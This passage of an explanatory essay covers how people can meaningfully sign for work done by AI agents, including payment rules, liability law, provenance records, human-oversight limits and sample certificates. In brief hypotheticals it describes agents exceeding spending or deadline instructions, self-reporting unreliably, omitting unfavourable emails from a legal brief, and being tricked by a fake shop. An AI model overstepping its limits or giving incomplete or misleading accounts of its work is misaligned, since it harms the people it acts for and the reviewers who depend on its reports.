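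The right people signed with the right keys, and the signatures verified, but a cryptographic signature doesn't show what the signer meant to approve. Requiring several signatures added little protection because all the signers relied on the same faulty display. Their signing devices showed the real transaction, but as technical data that few people could have interpreted.

A signer must therefore be able to see what they are signing, in a form they can understand and through software that an attacker who controls the first screen doesn't also control. Leo's bank app, for example, could look up the item number itself and display "women's 9" instead of repeating the agent's title. A shopper might find two screens tedious for a pair of shoes, but the extra minute would have been worthwhile with $1.5 billion at stake.

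### How the card networks' schemes differ

The card networks have built their own schemes, which differ in how much weight they give to the agent's identity and to what the customer approved. Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol to help merchants distinguish legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. Under the protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop. The signature identifies the agent, much as an organisation's electronic seal shows where a document came from, but on its own it doesn't show what the customer wanted, such as shoes in a men's size 9.

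Mastercard registers agents and gives them tokens in place of card numbers. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links the customer's identity, the instruction and what the agent did. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that helps merchants fight disputed charges, notes that Mastercard's published principles don't specify who is liable.

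Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to Chargeflow's summary, the October edition of Visa's rules requires agent providers to get the cardholder's consent, follow only the cardholder's criteria and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. The rules also make the cardholder responsible for "any actions" the provider takes. But they are a contract among banks, merchants and other companies in Visa's network, so they can't remove the protections that a statute gives cardholders.

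In a third effort, EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft framework in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let everyone involved in a card payment see what the customer authorised, information they don't routinely exchange today.

None of the three has created a separate procedure for disputes about agents. TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a software vendor's newsletter, adds that Visa's record-keeping rules preserve what the agent processed but not the reasoning behind it. In the case of Leo's late shoes, that reasoning is the important part because it might show that the agent dropped the Friday deadline when it drew up his mandate.

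OpenAI has avoided some of these problems for now by having users of its ChatGPT Wallet approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. The wallet launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date.

### Who pays under US law

Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, limits Leo's loss if a thief uses his debit card. He loses at most $50 if he tells the bank within two business days, and at most $500 if he takes longer. If he still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the statement, he can lose everything taken after that.

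The regulation's limits on customer losses apply only to "unauthorized" transfers. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. In the official commentary's example, a customer lends a card to a relative or co-worker who spends more than agreed, and the customer bears the full loss. If Leo gives an agent his debit card with a limit of $120 and it spends $900, he would lose the full $900 under this rule, compared with $50 for a theft he reported at once.

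Lawyers disagree about how firmly the rule applies to software. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, treats the matter as largely settled in the banks' favour, whether the customer gave the credentials to a human or an AI. A Consumer Bankers Association white paper finds it uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agents. In November 2026, Chargeflow found no guidance on the question from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance agency.

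The uncertainty is mostly about whether an agent is a "person" to whom Leo gave his card, but either way he would struggle to show that the payment was unauthorised. An unauthorised transfer is one that a person other than the consumer initiates. If the agent is only Leo's tool, then Leo initiated the payment himself. If the company behind the agent initiated it, he gave that company access. The regulation also requires that the consumer received no benefit, but Leo received a pair of shoes.

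Leo's position improves if a criminal was involved. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if someone makes it with stolen or fraudulently obtained login details, so Leo should be covered if a thief copies his password from the agent's memory. It is much less clear whether he is covered if a fake shop tricks the agent into paying with its legitimate access.

Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers. That rule would help a customer whose bank sent $1,100 for a $110 purchase, but it is less likely to help if the bank sent the correct amount for the wrong shoes.

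Under credit-card rules, a customer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. But use counts as authorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent with a valid token may well have apparent authority. Credit-card customers can also dispute goods that didn't arrive as agreed. If the shop promised Friday, Leo has a good claim. If it promised Wednesday and the agent accepted, the shop delivered the shoes as agreed, and Leo's complaint is about the agent.

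At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This is attractive because the provider can test and repair the agent, and can spread the cost over many customers. But it is hard to know what the instructions were, since a customer who regrets buying shoes can always say the agent misunderstood. A signed limit of $120 settles such a dispute, but the protocol's list of conditions doesn't cover most of what people tell a shopping assistant.

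Until the law changes, Leo's safest course is to limit what the agent can reach. In its account of the conference, PYMNTS warns that a shopping task could give software more access to a bank account than the purchase needs. A mandate for one payment of up to $120 limits Leo's loss to $120, whoever turns out to be liable.

### The exact amount and payee in Europe

European payment law sets a stricter standard for approval. Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must generally tie a customer's approval of an online payment to a specific amount and payee, and show the customer both. If either changes, the approval is no longer valid. This rule, known as dynamic linking, stops a criminal from turning an approved payment of €110 to a shoe shop into one of €1,100 to somebody else.

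The requirement to approve an exact amount and a single payee fits AP2 well when Leo is present and approves a finished basket. An instruction such as "Up to €120 at either of these two shops" specifies neither. The agent's provider could ask Leo to approve the final purchase, but then the agent couldn't buy while he sleeps. Alternatively, the provider could look for an exception. Some exist for small payments and for payments that the shop initiates under an earlier agreement.

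For payments initiated through the payee, the directive adds a safeguard that US law lacks. If the customer didn't approve an exact amount and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected, they can generally claim a refund within eight weeks. For example, a hotel guest can dispute an unexpectedly high minibar bill. Leo couldn't use this safeguard against a €110 charge under a €120 limit. Dynamic linking wouldn't have helped him either, because it covers the amount and the payee but not what he receives.

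If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank can't prove its case just by showing that somebody used the card or app. Banks in the EU and the United Kingdom usually have to refund unauthorised payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But an agent's purchase may be authorised and still be wrong. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide the resulting loss among the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader.

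### Rulings and proposals in 2026

Regulators have mostly asked questions so far. Chargeflow reports that the UK Treasury's consultation on whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for agents closed on 6 October, and that the Treasury had not responded by mid-November. In September the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said it was too early for new laws on agents, but warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

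The most detailed proposal is the European Commission's Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November. Under article 26, consumers would choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. Whatever they chose, the provider would have to disclose any payment or conflict of interest behind a recommendation and get the consumer's confirmation. This would apply to an agent that recommends one shoe shop because the shop pays it. The proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law and doesn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't decide whether Leo's bank has to refund him.

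Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. In August the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, narrowed the reach of the federal computer-fraud statute in the case, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* (2026), which calls the decision a potentially significant early victory for the industry. The statute concerns access to computers without authorisation, so the ruling may affect which shops an agent can enter, but not who pays for what it buys.

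### Liability that needs no signature

People can also be liable for an agent's acts without having signed or approved anything. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at the full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy, published on another page of the site, didn't allow claims after travel.

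Air Canada refused the refund and suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the opposite rule would be hard to defend. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, and a customer had no way to know that one page of the website was more reliable than another.

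California has put part of this into a statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that somebody else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. If the shop's agent issues a double refund and then wrongly charges the customer's card to recover it, the shop can argue that it tested the agent carefully, but not that the agent acted on its own.

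The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the person has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by updates under their control, which matters for an agent whose model may change every few months.

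The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data such as family photographs, but not purely financial loss. If Leo's agent deletes his photographs while tidying up old receipts, he may have a claim for the cost of restoring them, whatever he clicked on beforehand. If it buys the wrong shoes, he has to rely on contract and payment law.

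## Proposals for what the signature should say

Courts can make a company pay for its agent's mistakes even if nobody signed anything. But a colleague who sees a green tick still has to guess what the developer meant by it, and several groups have proposed ways to make that meaning clear.

### Making the signer choose a meaning

Since the 1990s, US drug regulators have required people who sign electronic records, such as a factory's log of a batch of tablets, to state what their signature means. A notice in the Federal Register (1997) introduced the rule. The current text, in eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, requires each signature to appear with the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The same details must appear whenever somebody displays or prints the record.

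The online shop could easily copy this by replacing its "approve" button with a short menu. A developer who chose "approval" would consent to the release without claiming to have reviewed the code.

However, a word like "review" doesn't show what the reviewer did. A reader of the trade magazine BioPharm International asked for help after an auditor criticised their company's documents. Up to ten reviewers had signed some of them with their names and titles, but the company had never defined what each should review. Without that definition, each reviewer could sign in good faith while assuming that someone else had checked the doses.

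A company can define what "review" means for each signer by writing down each reviewer's job, so that the chemist's review covers the doses and the engineer's covers the equipment. This works well for a factory that makes the same tablet every week. But a developer may review three files one day and thirty the next, so each record has to include the scope of the review.

### Leaving some statements to machines

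Computers can record many facts more reliably than a signer can remember them. SLSA, an industry standard for software security, sets out how to record the way a program was made. The build system, which turns source code into a finished program, writes a statement in a common format called in-toto. The statement contains the program's hash, the inputs used and the build system's identity. The build system then signs the statement, often through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to a login and lists it in a public log.

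Anyone can then check that the program customers are running came from a particular version of the code, but they have to trust the build system. *package v1* describes the build system as "trusted to have correctly performed the operation" and to have filled in the record.

A build record starts too late to show who wrote the code. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the coding-tool company Cursor, covers that earlier step. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) explains that ordinary version-control tools show that a line changed but not whether a person or an AI changed it. The draft standard labels each contribution as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Here is a simplified record for part of the refund code, based on the sample in Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*:

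| Entry | Value | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 23:14 | Whether anyone was at the keyboard |
| Revision | 7f3a91 | Whether this version reached customers |
| Tool | A coding agent, version 2 | What the agent had permission to change |
| File | Refund limits, lines 40–212 | Whether the lines follow the shop's refund policy |
| Contributor | AI | Whether a person dictated the design or typed one sentence |
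| Conversation | A link to the session | Whether the developer read it |

Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026), in *coding-assistants*, suggested a short record for the Linux kernel's disclosure tag, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and found it easy to teach his agent to fill in the brackets. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis proposes a fuller record in *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026), covering the tool, the model, every prompt, the AI's role and, optionally, its reasoning. A reviewer will read Ryabitsev's tag and probably skip a forty-line header, but the prompts would be much more useful to an investigator.

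Who fills in the record also matters. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is a "post-hoc mirage", and that regulators should rely only on records that the surrounding infrastructure captures as the work happens. By that standard, Ryabitsev's tag is weak evidence because the agent writes it. If the agent reports that 412 tests passed, the shop should check the test server's own log.

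The Linux Foundation's TRACE standard takes this further by using the computer's hardware to authenticate records of what an agent did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft.

Even a perfect record of this kind shows only how the work was made, not whether it is good, just as a factory can document every step of making a bad tablet. The records are still useful because a developer no longer has to vouch from memory for where 2,000 lines of code came from, and can use the signature for things that only a person can state.

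### Signing the specification

Other proposals would have people sign a description of what the work must do and have machines check the work against it. Robert Martin's tests around code he hadn't read were an informal version. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that AI would make a stricter version common, in which software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. People would then mostly have to make sure that the specification was right.

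A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Nobody needs to read an agent's proof, even if it runs to thousands of lines, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. A person still has to read the statement the agent proved, along with the definitions and assumptions behind it.

Suppose the shop wants a guarantee that it never refunds more than the customer paid. The agent represents money as a natural number of cents and proves that the price minus the refunds is never below zero. But in Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 5,000 minus 8,000 is 0. The statement is therefore true of every program, including one that refunds $80 on a $50 order.

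The developer notices this and asks for a proof that guarantees total refunds are at most the price, but a program that never refunds anybody also satisfies that requirement. The specification needs a second line saying that every valid request within the time limit gets paid. Somebody also has to compare the time limit with the shop's policy.

There is evidence that mistakes collect in these places. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems whose developers had proved important properties about them. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols the proofs covered. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions, mostly about the unproved software around the proved code, and from errors in the specifications and checking tools.

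Signing a specification saves time if the specification is much shorter than the work. If the refund rules take 40 lines, the developer could review them at five minutes a line in three hours and 20 minutes, compared with five and a half hours for the code. She can also test the rules before signing by inventing a few bad programs and checking whether the rules would reject them.

Most work can't be specified this way. No formal statement captures what makes a legal brief persuasive, and a proof about a footbridge holds only if the soil is what the engineer assumed. In those fields people can sign parts of a specification, such as the list of loads or legal issues, but they still have to examine the result.

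### Evidence of checking and limits on approvals

A company could also require signers to record what they examined and for how long, and could limit how much each signer may approve in a day. Time records and logins are easy to fake or misread, as the debt-collection cases showed. A limit on volume is harder to get around, and US law already imposes one on laboratories.

In 1987, newspapers revealed that some laboratories were misreading cervical smear tests because technicians were rushing. Congress passed a law the next year. Under the resulting rules, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. The laboratory must set a lower limit for any technician whose results call for it, and someone must recheck at least 10% of the cases judged normal. If the technician views only the areas that software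 picks out, the slide counts as half, so the daily limit doubles. Doubling it is reasonable only if the software rarely misses abnormal cells.

Code is harder to ration than slides, which are much alike, because a change to a program may be three lines or 3,000. A developer who has used four of five approvals could combine the next ten changes into one. A limit on lines or on hours of review would be harder to evade. It would also make the shortage of reviewers visible, since the remaining work would pile up in a queue.

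The company could then send people only the work that needs them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" for an agent's actions. Software sorts the actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it, then blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The gate is meant to prevent approval fatigue, in which people approve requests by reflex.

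Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty. If one reviewer rushes through all 1,000 and catches 15% of the faults, she finds three. If the gate sends her only 100 changes, including 15 of the faulty ones, and she has time to catch two thirds of those, she finds ten. The five faulty changes that the gate didn't send her go through unreviewed, so the result depends heavily on the sorting. A person should sign for the sorting rules too, and the records of the other 900 changes should show that nobody reviewed them.

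### Leaving responsibility with the organisation

Companies already usually pay for their employees' mistakes. Some writers would go further and make firms strictly liable for their AI agents, so that a firm pays even if it was careful. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends this so that a firm can't avoid liability by pointing to its agent's reasoning. The individual signer could then have the smaller duty of truthfully reporting what they checked.

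At the shop, the developer would state that she read three of the forty files. If the code paid refunds twice, the shop would bear the loss. She would be held responsible only if she hadn't read those three files or had ignored a problem she found in them.

People might take less care if they don't answer for the result. Studies of audit partners give some support to this worry, though the British and American findings differ. But a developer who expects blame for every fault has a reason to write as little as possible about what she skipped. Managers need that information most, because they decide how many reviewers to hire.

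The arrangement also needs an organisation that can pay. A lawyer who practises alone can pass the loss only to an insurer. And an employer cannot take over the personal duties of a lawyer who signs a filing or an engineer who seals a design.

### Signatures that supply someone to blame

A more sceptical view is that organisations want a human signature mainly to have somebody to blame. The best-known version of this worry is in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

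Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

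Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

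Elish connects this to a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. A developer who takes "full responsibility" for an agent's 2,000 lines is in a similar position, since anyone looking for someone to blame will find her name on the approval.

The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide blame fairly. The software misclassified the woman as she crossed the road, and Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. Investigators also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She failed at her job, but Uber had assigned her the tedious task of watching a car that usually needed no help.

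Elish wrote about public blame in a handful of accidents and didn't claim that blame always falls on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly. By the time the press reported the overdoses, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians mostly escaped blame.

Signers also differ in how much they could have checked. David Cooper, the local lawyer in the Lexos case, could have looked up the citations before he signed, so his $1,000 fine was reasonable. A reviewer with three minutes for 2,000 lines can't check them properly. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly argues that an accountable person needs real discretion as well as something to lose, and that people in a moral crumple zone lack that discretion. A company that wants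 to be fair to its signers therefore has to give them time to check the work and the authority to refuse to sign.

Ben Green's criticism is harder to answer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. The policies still make flawed tools look acceptable, so agencies adopt the tools and vendors avoid blame for the harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes the vague promise of a "human in the loop" as similar to greenwashing.

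Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human check works. The public would then review the justification and evidence. The shop could similarly test its reviewers with planted faults before relying on their approval. Institutions can also approve bad tools, and a private company has no public to consult, but requiring evidence would still suit the shop well.

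Later research partly supports Green. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person lowered performance, but when the people were better, the combination helped. A signature may therefore become less useful as a check as agents improve, even if the law still requires someone to sign. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, though, because a company often doesn't know beforehand which will be better at a particular task.

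In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible overseers feel. They had 274 people watch videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. An AI left each participant with one, two, four or six possible actions. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, and two options were enough to restore the feeling. They did not hold the drone's developer more responsible instead. Those with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI had removed the wrong ones. The participants were amateurs in a simulation, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, the experiment suggests that a company could make signers feel responsible by offering them a choice that changes nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". A likely example is a "reject"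 button, next to an "approve" button, that nobody has time to justify using.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent empty oversight by specifying what the overseer must be able to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

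Article 14, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), also requires overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness may not help much. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with an AI's help.

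Article 14 mostly requires that a person can step in to stop a system, but that person may never look at most of its output. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the system's log must include their identities. This comes close to requiring two signatures, each with a defined meaning.

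Few of the duties apply yet. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products until 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gained itself time. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the new dates, companies will settle by contract, if at all, whether a human fallback is real.

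The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists tools that sort job applications, score exams and assess credit among the high-risk tools. A bank that scores loan applicants will have to comply with the Act. The list generally doesn't cover an ordinary change to refund code, a private lawyer's brief or a pair of running shoes, so the people who sign for those need their own wording.

### A certificate for a code merge

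The developer at the online shop could sign this:

- Origin: An AI agent wrote these 2,000 lines from my instruction. The build record is attached. I know of no reason why we may not use the code.
- Authority: I consent to its release once a second person has approved it.
- Checking: I read the three files listed below, about 300 lines, and compared the refund limits with our written policy. I did not read the other 1,700 lines. The test server ran 412 tests, and all passed.
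- Responsibility: The company answers to customers for faults. I answer for the truth of this certificate.

Suppose some customers get their refunds twice. When the payment company is slow to reply, the code treats the refund as failed and sends another. The fault is in the 1,700 unread lines, and no test covers a slow reply.

The developer's certificate is still true. An auditor can see within a minute that nobody claimed to have read the faulty part, and can ask why the second person approved it. That person needs a separate certificate, because otherwise both signatures would depend on a single reading of 300 lines. If the fault had been in the three files, the auditor would ask how carefully the developer read them, and her certificate would be false if she had never opened them.

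The company's lawyers may dislike a written admission that it released unread code. But a bare tick might not protect the company, since its computer records could show how short the review was, as Pressler & Pressler's did. The admission also gives the company a chance to have someone read the payment code before customers find the fault.

### A certificate for a court brief

A lawyer can't use a certificate to reduce the duties in Rule 11, so this one would be an addition to the ordinary signature. It covers the brief about faulty heaters, for which an agent read 4,000 pages of emails:

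- Origin: An AI agent drafted sections 2 and 3 and summarised the emails. I wrote the rest.
- Authority: I represent the company, and it has authorised this filing.
- Checking: I read the cited part of all 30 authorities and compared each with the brief. I searched separately for cases against us. I read 200 pages of the emails myself.
- Responsibility: I answer to the court for the whole filing, including the agent's sections.

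The brief says customers rarely complained, but the agent left out 60 angry messages to the sales team. If each message is on a different page, a lawyer who read a random 200 of the 4,000 pages would find three of them on average. The chance of finding none is about 0.95^60, or 5%, so the lawyer would very likely have discovered the problem.

But the draft doesn't say the sample was random. If the agent chose the 200 pages from its file of formal complaints, the lawyer could read every one, find nothing wrong and sign truthfully. The last sentence under "Checking" should therefore read "I read 200 pages of the emails, which ordinary software picked at random." A lawyer who relied on the agent's selection could not truthfully sign that.

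Lawyers may object that describing their research shows the other side some of their preparation, which US courts normally protect. They could instead keep the details in their own files and show them only to a judge who asks. The other side would learn less, and the lawyers would still have to do the research before signing.

### A certificate for an agent's purchase

Leo wants his agent to buy shoes while he sleeps. He could sign the following:

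- Origin: This instruction comes from me. The agent wrote the attached list of shoes.
- Authority: The agent may buy one pair from the list for up to $120 in total, but only if the shop promises delivery by Friday 11 December.
- Checking: I read the names and sizes on the list as my bank's app displayed them. I have not read the shops' terms.
- Responsibility: I will pay for a purchase that meets these conditions. The agent's provider will repay me for one that doesn't.

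Leo's signature alone can't bind the provider to the last sentence, so the provider has to sign it too. The wording also couldn't take away any protection the law already gives Leo.

Suppose the shoes cost $110 and arrive the following Wednesday because the agent accepted that delivery date. The agent has broken a written condition, so the provider owes Leo the money. If the pair is a women's 9 and the bank's app showed that size, Leo approved the wrong shoes and would have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

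Providers would charge for taking on this risk. If one purchase in 50 breaks a condition and costs the provider $110, the promise costs an average of $2.20 per purchase before any returns. That may be cheap enough for shoes, but a provider would probably want a lower limit, or a second confirmation from Leo, before making the same promise about a $3,000 holiday.
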